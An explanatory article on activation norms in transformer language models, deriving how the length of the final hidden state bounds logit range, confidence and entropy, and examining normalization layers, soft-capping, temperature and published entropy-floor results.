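# Activation norms and what they can guarantee about a model's behaviour

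## What is an activation norm, and what would a guarantee based on it say?

An activation norm is the length of the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one of its layers for a given input. A network works in stages: each layer takes a vector, transforms it with learned weights and passes a new vector to the next layer, until the last one yields the output. The vector at any stage goes by the name *activation* or *hidden state*. For a hidden state $x$ with $d$ entries, the usual (Euclidean) norm is

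$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2},$$

so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Other norms exist. The maximum norm, for instance, is the largest absolute entry, here 4.

In language models these vectors are long. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model patterned on Meta's Llama 3, with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes.

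The norm interests people who want assurance about a model's behaviour because it reduces thousands of numbers to one that a developer can compute on every input, and because several theorems use that number to derive a statement about the output. A theorem also covers prompts that nobody has tested, which matters because nobody can test a language model on every prompt. A guarantee of this kind would have the form "whenever this hidden state has norm at most $R$, no token gets a probability above $p$", or "no change shorter than $r$ moves the output by more than $\delta$". To judge such a guarantee, a reader needs to know which vector it concerns and something about how the model gets from that vector to the output.

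### Hidden states in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token of the text, the token's embedding, and then runs these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for a token the *residual stream*. It is the plain sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers:

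$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L.$$

Updates can reinforce or cancel one another, so the norm of the stream may rise or fall along the way.

A block has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network that treats each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens: for token $i$ it gives each token $j$ a weight and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. In the notation of Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, the result for token $i$ is

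$$\sum_j P_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad P_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \frac{x_i^\top Q^\top K x_j}{\sqrt{k}} \right)_{j},$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices with $k$ rows each, and softmax (its formula follows below) turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. In models that generate text, the sum runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

### Normalization layers, and why "the" norm is ambiguous

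Transformers also contain layers whose whole purpose is to control the size of vectors. The most common one today is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. With the small constant that implementations add, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\|x-\mu\|^2/d + \varepsilon}} + b.$$

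$\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, which LayerNorm subtracts from each entry. The vector $g$ holds one learned gain per coordinate, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $b$ is a learned offset. The constant $\varepsilon$, $10^{-5}$ in the Llama-style model above, prevents division by zero. If the entries of $x$ average to zero and $b$ is zero, the two layers give the same output.

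With gains of one, no offset and $\varepsilon$ left out, RMSNorm divides the earlier example, (3, 4), by $5/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.54$ and returns (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 3.5, to get (−0.5, 0.5), then divides by the standard deviation, 0.5, and returns (−1, 1). Both results have length $\sqrt{2}$. In $d$ dimensions the length is $\sqrt{d}$, so a normalized hidden state of 4,096 numbers has length 64.

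*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that RMSNorm first places every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and the gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt{d}\,|g_i|$. The output has exactly the same length for every input only if all the gains have the same absolute value, as they do at the start of training, when they usually all equal one. After training, the output's length depends on the direction of $x$ but hardly at all on the length of $x$, which the division removes.

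Where these layers sit matters as much as what they compute. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after every update. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, analysed the alternative, the *pre-norm* transformer, in which each part of a block reads a normalized copy and adds its result to the unnormalized stream:

$$a = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = a + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(a)).$$

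After the last block comes one more normalization, $h = \mathrm{Norm}(x^{(L)})$, and only then the step that produces scores for the next token.

Every layer of a pre-norm transformer therefore has two activation norms. The norm of the residual stream is unconstrained, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) lists its possible growth with depth among the weaknesses of the pre-norm design. The gains limit the norm of the normalized copy. A theorem about the normalized copy does not carry over to the stream, or vice versa, and a paper that reports "the activation norm" may mean either.

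Pre-norm with RMSNorm is the usual arrangement, but some models differ. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) lists OLMo 2, which normalizes the output of each part instead of its input, and Gemma 3, which normalizes both. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, he describes a larger departure in DeepSeek V4, which replaces the single residual stream with four parallel ones, so "the hidden state of a token" needs a new definition there.

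### From the hidden state to a probability

The last step is a linear map, the *unembedding matrix*, with one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying row $w_i$ with the final hidden state $h$ gives that token's score, its *logit*:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h.$$

The $h$ in this formula is the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, after the last normalization. Usage of the term "final hidden state" varies, and Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, uses it for the vector before that normalization.

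Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and for any two tokens $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. Raising both logits by 5 doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, but a far smaller change in their difference can reverse which word is more likely. The *logit range*, the largest logit minus the smallest, is therefore more useful than the size of the logits.

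Users of language models can also divide all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature.

Two numbers describe how decided the resulting distribution is. *Confidence* is the largest probability, $\max_i p_i$. *Entropy* measures spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all $V$ tokens are equally likely, where it equals $\log V$. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that ceiling is 11.76 nats.

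Papers use "confidence" to mean different things. *ConfLayers* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation by skipping layers, defines it as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, which is different from the largest probability. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats if one other token has the remaining probability, but 6.57 nats if that probability is spread evenly over the other 128,255 tokens. So a limit on the largest probability does not determine the entropy, and each needs its own theorem.

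### A two-class example

The smallest case has two classes and hidden states with two entries. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, so that the logits are just the entries of $h$. Softmax then reduces to

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = w_1\cdot h - w_2 \cdot h.$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ the gap $\Delta$ is 1 and class 1 gets probability 0.73. Doubling the length of $h$ without changing its direction doubles both logits, so the gap also doubles and class 1 gets 0.88. Multiplying $h$ by any positive number scales the gap but cannot change its sign, so the chosen class stays the same.

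| $h$ | Norm | Gap $\Delta$ | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| (20, 10) | 22.36 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The vector (3, 3) in the last row is nearly as long as (4, 2), but it points midway between the classes, so the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. A long hidden state therefore allows high confidence but doesn't guarantee it. The outputs are also the same whichever class is correct, so if the right answer is class 2, doubling $h$ makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

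### Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

Confidence and entropy describe the output for one input. A separate question is how far the output moves when something upstream changes, and the standard measure for that is the *Lipschitz constant*. For a function $f$ on a set $S$ of inputs it is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f; S) = \sup_{x \neq y \,\in\, S} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

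If the Lipschitz constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The *local* Lipschitz constant at a point is the norm of the derivative there, which is the steepest slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the result that, for a differentiable function on a convex set, the constant for the whole set is the supremum of the local constants.

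Limiting the norm of the activations entering a layer can make the layer's Lipschitz constant finite when it would otherwise be infinite. The function $f(x) = x^2$ is a simple example. Its slope at $x$ has size $2|x|$, which grows without limit, so no finite constant works for the whole number line, but on the interval from $-R$ to $R$ the constant is $2R$. Self-attention also needs a limit on its input to have a finite constant.

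Tokens are discrete, so a text input cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Theorems of this type therefore usually apply to changes in the embeddings or in a later hidden state.

### Bounds, estimates and correlations

Papers on activation norms often use similar words for claims of quite different strength. The two-class example shows the differences. Suppose the gap $\Delta$ grows from 1 to 2. This raises the probability of class 1 by 0.150, from 0.731 to 0.881.

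A *bound* holds for every input that meets its stated condition. The curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ has Lipschitz constant exactly 1/4, as Luo and colleagues prove (some earlier papers give 1). So a change of 1 in the gap moves the probability by at most 0.25 from any starting point, even if someone chooses the input to maximise the change. The actual change can be much smaller.

A *first-order estimate* takes the slope at one input and extends it in a straight line. At $\Delta = 1$ the slope is 0.197, which puts the new probability at 0.928. The true value is 0.881, and the slope alone doesn't reveal the error. At a gap of 10, the same line predicts a probability of 2.5. Second-order estimates have the same weakness. Xu uses one for how far a change in the logits moves the predicted distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.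 If "cup" and "glass" start out even and one logit rises by $\epsilon$ while the other falls by $\epsilon$, the estimate is $\epsilon^2/2$ and the exact value is $\log\cosh\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ they agree to within 0.2%, but at $\epsilon = 3$ the estimate is 4.5 and the true value is 2.3. These estimates are useful for studying small changes, but a safety argument cannot rely on one without a separate proof of how large the error can get.

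A *correlation* is a pattern in the inputs that somebody happened to measure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures the average log-probability of emitted tokens and the average entropy in three small models, and reports that when one is high the other tends to be low. That is useful to know about those models on those prompts, but it is not a law, because two distributions can both have confidence 0.5 and yet have entropies of 0.69 and 6.57 nats. The pattern may fail on prompts unlike those in the dataset, or on prompts chosen by an attacker.

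A bound can be true and still useless as a guarantee. If the gap grows from 1 to 10, the limit of 1/4 implies only that the probability of class 1 ends up no higher than $0.731 + 9 \times 0.25 = 2.98$. No probability exceeds 1, so this bound rules out nothing and is called *vacuous*. A promise that the entropy of the Llama-style model stays below 12 nats is also vacuous, since its vocabulary allows no more than 11.76. The same formula was informative when the gap changed by 1, so whether it is useful depends on the numbers put into it. Castin and colleagues note that robustness guarantees from global Lipschitz constants tend to be too loose, which is why later work turned to local ones.

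A guarantee that assumes the norm is at most $R$ covers only inputs that meet this condition. An operator may check the condition on each input while the model runs, and the guarantee doesn't apply when the check fails. Alternatively, the architecture may enforce the condition. In a normalized transformer, the vectors that enter attention never exceed a radius that depends only on the normalization layer's learned parameters, so a bound that uses this radius as $R$ covers all inputs.

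The norm-based theorems bound three properties of the output. They set a minimum for entropy (how spread out the distribution is), a maximum for confidence (the probability of the most likely token), and a maximum for sensitivity (how far the output can move when the input or a hidden state changes by a given amount).

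## How does the length of the final hidden state limit confidence and entropy?

A short final hidden state cannot produce logits that lie far apart, so its length limits how confident the output can be. The norm $\|h\|$ bounds the logit range $R$, which in turn bounds confidence and entropy. Each step of the proof holds for all inputs.

### From length to logit range

The logits of two tokens differ by $z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

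$$R \le D_W\,\|h\|, \qquad D_W = \max_{i,j}\|w_i - w_j\|.$$

$D_W$ is the largest distance between two rows of the unembedding matrix. It depends only on the weights, so a developer can compute it once and use it for every input. The two sides of the bound are equal when $h$ points along the line joining the two farthest rows. If the output layer also adds a learned offset to each logit, the range of the offsets must be added to the bound.

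### From range to confidence

If token 1 is the most likely one, its softmax probability is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq 1} e^{-(z_1-z_j)}}.$$

No gap in the sum exceeds $R$, so each of the $V-1$ terms is at least $e^{-R}$, and

$$\max_i p_i \le \frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{-R}}.$$

Equality holds when the top token leads by $R$ and all the others tie. Solved for the range, the formula gives the least $R$ that permits a confidence of $p$:

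$$R \ge \log\frac{(V-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

With the Llama-style model's 128,256 tokens, 50% confidence requires a logit range of at least 11.76, 90% requires 13.96 and 99% requires 16.36. Reducing the probability left for the other tokens by another factor of ten adds only about 2.3 to the required range, because softmax exponentiates the logits. At the normalized length of 64 (with gains of one), the bound permits 99% confidence if two rows of the unembedding matrix are at least 0.26 apart.

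Face recognition researchers derived similar formulas years earlier. They train a classifier with one class per person and fix the length of the feature vector, so they need to know how long it has to be. *AdaCos* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the same ceiling, $e^s/(e^s+C-1)$ for $C$ classes and a scale $s$, assuming that the other classes' logits do not fall below zero. With 10 classes and a scale of 5, the ceiling is 0.94. *CosFace* (2018) proves that the scale must be at least $\frac{C-1}{C}\log\frac{(C-1)p}{1-p}$, which for large $C$ is the condition on $R$ above.

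*L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) tests a slightly different version, $\log\frac{p(C-2)}{1-p}$. For 13,403 people and a confidence of 0.9, the formula gives a radius of 11.7, and the fixed-length network beat ordinary softmax training once the radius exceeded 12. For 58,207 people it gives 13.2, but the improvement appeared only above 30. The derivation assumes that the classes can all sit at least 90 degrees apart, which requires fewer classes than twice the number of dimensions. The features had 512 dimensions, so both datasets broke this assumption. When rows are closer together, the second-highest logit is closer to the highest, and the network needs a longer vector to reach the same confidence. A language model with 128,256 rows in 4,096 dimensions also breaks the assumption. The range in the formula is therefore necessary for a given confidence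 but may not be sufficient.

### From range to entropy

Entropy equals $\log V$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from the uniform distribution. To bound that divergence, multiply all logits by a number $t$ and let $t$ grow from 0, where the distribution is uniform, to 1, where it is $p$. Write $A(t) = \log\sum_j e^{tz_j}$. Its first derivative is the mean of the logits under the distribution at $t$, and its second derivative is their variance. Writing out the divergence and integrating by parts gives

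$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = A'(1) - A(1) + A(0) = \int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(z)\,dt.$$

The logits all lie in an interval of length $R$, so none is farther than $R/2$ from the midpoint. Their mean squared distance from the midpoint is thus at most $R^2/4$, and the variance is never larger than that. The integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which leaves

$$H(p) \ge \log V - \frac{R^2}{8}.$$

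For $V = 128{,}256$ this floor reaches zero at a range of 9.70 and says nothing beyond. It gives up too early, because the variance cannot stay at its maximum for the whole path. The exact minimum takes a little more work. The slope of the entropy with respect to one logit is $-p_a(\log p_a + H)$. Raising the logit of a token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ therefore lowers the entropy, and so does lowering the logit of a token below that level. At the minimum every logit must sit at one end of the range. What remains is to choose how many sit at the top, and the best share gives

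$$H(p) \ge \log V - (s - 1 - \log s), \qquad s = \frac{R}{1-e^{-R}}.$$

For small $R$ the subtracted term agrees with $R^2/8$, but for large $R$ it grows only about as fast as $R$. At a range of 10, the distribution with the lowest entropy has about 52 tokens tied at the top. From a range of about 14 upward, the lowest entropy comes from a single top token, and the last column of the table uses that case.

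| Range $R$ | Highest possible confidence | $\log V - R^2/8$ (nats) | Exact lowest entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 11.64 | 11.64 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 8.64 | 9.34 |
| 10 | 0.147 | below 0 | 5.06 |
| 14 | 0.904 | below 0 | 1.45 |
| 16.36 | 0.990 | below 0 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | below 0 | 0.006 |

So the guarantee is strong when the logits span a range of 10 but nearly empty when they span 17. How useful it is for a given model depends on whether the model's logit range falls below or above that interval.

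### Squared length as information gain

The integral also explains a finding about word vectors. When the logits are small, their variance hardly changes along the path, so the divergence is about half their variance under the uniform distribution. That variance is a quadratic function of $h$, a kind of squared length.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, use the same expansion around a different starting point, the average distribution of words in the corpus. Their result for the final hidden state of a language model is

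$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|h)\,\|\,\bar p\big) \approx (h-\bar h)^\top G\,(h-\bar h),$$

where $\bar p$ is the corpus average, $\bar h$ the mean hidden state and $G$ the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows when tokens occur with their average frequencies. The left side is twice the *information gain*, a measure of how much the context changes the prediction. The right side is the squared length of $h$ after subtracting the mean and rescaling each direction by its effect on the logits.

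Oyama and colleagues first checked the idea on simpler word vectors, trained on a corpus of 17 million words to predict which words occur nearby. "The" has an information gain of 0.04, since it can appear next to almost any word, while the rare "rajonas" has 11.31. In a regression on the frequent words, the raw squared norm already followed the information gain closely, with a coefficient of determination of 0.83. The fit was looser in language models. Of the four they tested, they present RoBERTa and Llama 2 as cases where the relationship is approximately linear.

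This is an estimate, not a bound, because it drops the cubic and higher terms. It must fail for long vectors because the information gain cannot exceed $-\log$ of the rarest token's average probability, whereas the squared length is unbounded. A hidden state at distance zero from the mean yields roughly the corpus average distribution, whose entropy is well below $\log V$ because a few words are very common. So although the two results share their algebra, a small value of this adjusted norm means that the context adds little information, whereas a small $\|h\|$ means that the output is nearly uniform.

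### Why a long vector guarantees nothing

A short vector forces high entropy, but no length forces low entropy. The vector (3, 3) showed this for two classes, and it also holds for a full vocabulary. If token A is the most likely for one direction of $h$ and token B for another, then turning $h$ gradually from the first direction to the second, at any fixed length, must at some point make the top two logits tie. At that point the confidence is at most 0.5 and the entropy is at least 0.69 nats. Away from a tie, the length needed for a confident output depends on how close the nearest tie is.

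A large enough lead of the top logit over the second does force high confidence. By a lemma in *Sessa* (2026), if the top logit of $n$ exceeds the second by at least $\log\frac{n-1}{\delta}$, the top token's probability is at least $1-\delta$. For 128,256 tokens and a probability of 99%, this lead is 16.37. The ceiling requires a range of almost the same size, 16.36, but the lead is a much stricter condition in practice because it requires every other token to be that far below the top one, while the range requires only one.

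For safety purposes, the norm is informative only when it is small, because a small norm can rule out a confident output. A model may well produce long hidden states and high confidence on inputs far from its training data.

### A published entropy floor, and its origin in attention

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, state an entropy floor for the output layer of a language model. They start from the length of the whole logit vector instead of its range. Let $\sigma_C$ be the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix (the most by which it can stretch any vector), $\sigma_h$ a limit on the absolute size of each entry of $h$, and $D$ the number of entries. Then the logit vector is no longer than $B = \sigma_C\,\sigma_h\sqrt{D}$, and their Theorem 4.2 reads

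$$H \ge \log\big(1+(V-1)\gamma\big) + \frac{B\sqrt{V(V-1)}\;\gamma}{1+(V-1)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-B\sqrt{V/(V-1)}}.$$

(The last line of their appendix proof omits a $\sqrt{D}$ from the exponents. The theorem itself has it.)

The proof looks for the logit vector of length $B$ with the lowest entropy. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that such a vector can contain only two different values, one positive and one negative, and the minimum has a single logit at the positive one:

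$$z_1 = B\sqrt{1-\tfrac1V}, \qquad z_2=\dots=z_V = -\frac{B}{\sqrt{V(V-1)}}.$$

One token's logit exceeds the tied logits of all the others by $B\sqrt{V/(V-1)}$, which is practically $B$ for a large vocabulary. This distribution has the same form as the one that attains the confidence ceiling, with $B$ in place of $R$.

For real models, $B$ is a much looser bound than $D_W\|h\|$. If all rows of the unembedding matrix have length $r$, then $D_W$ is at most $2r$, while $\sigma_C$ is at least $r\sqrt{V/D}$, or $5.6r$ for the Llama-style model. Using a limit on single entries loosens the bound even more, because a hidden state of length 64 whose largest entry is 10 is treated as if it had length 640. Since the bound exponentiates these numbers, a developer who wants a usable floor should measure $\|h\|$ and the distances between rows directly.

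Huang and colleagues adapted the proof from *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023), which proves the same inequality for attention. Attention has the same form as the output layer, with a query vector in place of $h$ and key vectors in place of the rows $w_i$, and softmax turns their dot products into weights. In the attention version of the theorem, the number of tokens $T$ replaces $V$, and the product of the spectral norms (largest singular values) of two matrices replaces $B$. One matrix combines the query and key weights, and the other is made from the inputs.

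Zhai and colleagues found that, across several tasks, attention entropy near zero coincided with unstable or diverging training. To test for a causal link, they cut the temperature in an image model's attention layers from 1 to 0.1 during training. Cutting it at epoch 10 collapsed the entropy in the first block and destabilised training. When they cut it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. As a remedy, they propose dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplying it by a learned number. In one grid of eight training configurations, the standard recipe diverged in seven, while all eight converged with the remedy. The learned number can still grow, however, so the method steadies the entropy but doesn't guarantee a fixed minimum.

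*QUEST* (2026) describes the query norm as a common factor on all of a token's attention logits, just as $\|h\|$ is a common factor on the output logits. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) assumes limits on the query and key norms and derives a limit on each attention logit from them. It notes that the result depends on this assumption and does not cover every trained transformer.

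*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a slightly looser form of the confidence ceiling, in which no weight exceeds $e^R/n$ for $n$ items with logit range $R$. If the range stays fixed while the text grows, every attention weight must shrink towards zero. The paper also reports measured ranges, which few of these papers do. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B had ranges between 2.28 and 14.78, with an average of 5.69. At 4,000 tokens, the confidence ceiling allows a weight of at most 6.9% on any one token for the average range and 99.8% for the largest. The bound is informative for an average attention head because there are thousands of tokens and their logits are close together.

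### Does a small hidden size prevent overconfidence?

Since $B$ contains $\sqrt{D}$, Huang and colleagues argue from their theorem that models with a small hidden size and a large vocabulary cannot concentrate their predictions and so are less prone to overconfidence. They offer this as an explanation for why *label smoothing* helped larger models more. This training method mixes the correct answer with a uniform distribution to discourage overconfidence. It improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model considerably, a 3-billion-parameter one less, and a 1-billion-parameter one least.

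The floor is too low to support the explanation. With a hidden size of $D = 2{,}048$, the small case in their comparison, and a vocabulary of $V = 128{,}256$ tokens, the floor excludes 99% confidence only if $B$ is below 16.4. If the entries of the unembedding matrix have root-mean-square size $a$, then $\sigma_C$ is at least $a\sqrt{V}$, and after a normalization with gains of one, $\sigma_h$ is at least 1. So $B$ is at least $a\sqrt{VD} \approx 16{,}200\,a$, which exceeds 16.4 once $a$ is above about 0.001. Transformer weights commonly start training at around 0.02. At that size, $B$ is at least 324 and the floor is at most about $10^{-133}$ nats.

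Even if $B$ is a loose bound, a hidden size of 2,048 leaves ample room for overconfidence, as a direct construction shows. Suppose the matrix has independent random entries of size 0.02, and a normalized hidden state, of length 45, points along the row of one token. That token's logit is about 41, while the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.9. The chosen token therefore gets a probability within $10^{-12}$ of 1, even though the matrix is untrained.

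The paper's measurements also contain a counterexample. Gemma2-2B has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, so by the argument it should be among the models least able to become overconfident. After fine-tuning on three instruction datasets, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on the multiple-choice exam MMLU was 0.343, 0.341 and 0.353. Llama 3 8B's errors were 0.113, 0.050 and 0.038. Label smoothing reduced Gemma's errors to 0.125, 0.020 and 0.016, which suggests that Gemma was overconfident, since by the paper's reasoning the method helps only against overconfidence. The pattern across the Llama sizes may be real, but a 1-billion-parameter model differs from an 8-billion-parameter one in much more than the width of its last layer.

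### Soft-capping and temperature

Huang and colleagues account for Gemma2-2B by pointing to *logit soft-capping*, which replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$ and so keeps it between $-c$ and $c$. They say this lowers the entropy floor and lets small models become overconfident, but their theorem implies the opposite. Soft-capping never makes a logit larger in absolute value, so it can only shorten the logit vector, and a smaller $B$ means a higher floor. In the same paragraph, they correctly state that dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 raises the floor.

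Soft-capping raises the entropy of every output unless all the logits are equal. The slope of the tanh curve is never more than 1, so the gaps between logits shrink while their order stays the same. The $k$ most likely tokens then hold a smaller share of the total probability for every $k$, and a distribution that is flatter in this sense always has higher entropy. A model trained with a cap may learn larger raw logits to compensate, but the cap itself still raises entropy, so Gemma2-2B's overconfidence needs some other explanation.

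A cap on the logits limits confidence and entropy for all inputs, but the limit is weak at usual settings. With 128,256 tokens, a cap of 30 lets logits differ by up to 60, so the highest possible confidence is $10^{-21}$ below 1 and the minimum entropy is $7\times10^{-20}$ nats. The cap would have to be below 8.2 to exclude 99% confidence, and below 7 to exclude 90%.

Raising the temperature involves the same trade-off. If the range of the raw logits can reach 60, a temperature of 3.7 is enough to keep every probability below 99%. But a user who can lower the temperature can remove this guarantee.

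Nobody sets caps at 7 because such a strict limit would apply to correct tokens as well as wrong ones, and most tokens in ordinary text follow almost inevitably from what precedes them. If no token can have more than a 90% chance of being sampled, the probability of reproducing a given 200-token passage is at most $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion.

### An output layer with a built-in entropy floor

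A designer can also set a minimum entropy directly, without using norms. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a function that transforms the logits before the final softmax. For image classification, the user picks a minimum entropy $H_0$, and the function works as follows.

1. It turns the network's ordinary output into one non-negative number $\kappa_i$ per class, in such a way that the sum $K$ of these numbers is at least $e^{H_0-1}$.
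2. For each class it finds the small number $x_i$ that solves $-x_i\log x_i = \kappa_i$.
3. It divides each $x_i$ by their sum $S$ to get probabilities.

The entropy of the result is $\log S + K/S$. For any $S$, this is at least $1+\log K$, which is at least $H_0$, so the lower bound holds for every image and any weights. However, step 2 has no closed formula, so the code uses an approximation, and the proof does not cover the approximation's error.

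The entropy floor was 1.2 nats for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.6 nats for CIFAR-10, which has 10. These floors limit the top class's probability to 88% on ImageNet and 89% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, went from 74.75% to 75.44% without data augmentation and from 76.93% to 77.30% with it, though the reported margins of about 0.4 points overlap in both cases. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.2 and 0.4 points. Such a floor can limit confidence without reducing accuracy because accuracy depends only on how the classes are ranked.

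For language models, Kang and colleagues reject a minimum entropy for each token, arguing that it would produce unintended tokens and could corrupt the whole response. Their variant leaves sampling unchanged and intervenes only in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that score above average. For each response, they average the entropy of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. If that average falls below a threshold (0.45 nats in the first stage of training), the update for tokens from above-average answers uses logits multiplied by 2. This sharpens the distribution only for computing the gradient, where it adds a term that pushes down the tokens to which the sharpened distribution gives extra weight. Those tokens were already likely, so pushing them down helps keep entropy up.

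The method worked well as a training aid. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, averaged 50.2 over six benchmarks when trained with it, compared with 45.7 under the standard algorithm, GRPO. On the 2025 AIME competition, the model scored 16.9, compared with 12.3 under GRPO, although a rival method that trains only on high-entropy tokens reached 17.7. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but stayed level with this method.

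The theorem for this variant is much weaker than the one for images. It requires five assumptions, several of them about how training behaves. For example, it assumes that a first-order approximation describes the change in entropy, and that the ordinary updates lower entropy by no more than a fixed proportion. The theorem gives a floor only for the expected entropy of responses during training. An individual token can still have a probability arbitrarily close to 1, and nothing in the model enforces the floor after training.

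## What happens to these bounds when the network normalizes its activations?

The confidence and entropy bounds depend on the length of $h$, the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. In nearly every language model, $h$ is the output of a final normalization layer, which gives it almost the same length for every input. The bounds still hold, but for a given model each has almost the same value for every prompt.

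### One length for every input

Replacing $x$ by $\alpha x$ in the RMSNorm formula, for any positive number $\alpha$, gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x) = g \odot \frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}} = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon/\alpha^2}}.$$

After normalization, the factor $\alpha$ remains only in the term containing $\varepsilon$. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits $\varepsilon$ and gives the property as an exact equality: $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. LayerNorm has the same property because the mean it subtracts is also multiplied by $\alpha$.

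The constant $\varepsilon$ matters only for very short vectors. With gains of one, a width of 4,096 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a residual vector of length 10 has an output length of 63.99 instead of 64, and a vector of length 1 has an output length of 62.7. The output length falls below 32, half the maximum, only when the vector is shorter than about 0.12. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, plotted the output lengths for Llama 3 and found them clustered just below the maximum.

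Since the gains can differ between coordinates, the bound on the logit range has to include them:

$$R \le \sqrt{d}\;\max_{i,j}\|g\odot(w_i-w_j)\|.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the model's weights and width. With $d = 4{,}096$, gains of one and a largest distance of 1 between rows, the range can reach 64. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the confidence ceiling is then $2\times10^{-23}$ below 1 and the entropy floor is about $10^{-21}$ nats, so both bounds are vacuous in practice.

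A distance of 1 is not unusually large. At the start of training, two rows with independent random entries of size 0.02 are about 1.8 apart, which gives a range of 116.

The logits are also constrained much more tightly than this range suggests. The gains and the unembedding matrix together map the sphere of normalized vectors to an ellipsoid, so all the model's logit vectors lie on that ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues use it as a signature to identify which model produced an output. They took outputs from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, Olmo 2 and gpt-oss, inverted each model's mapping on every output, and compared the length of the resulting vector with the radius of the sphere. The model that had produced the output always gave the closest match, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

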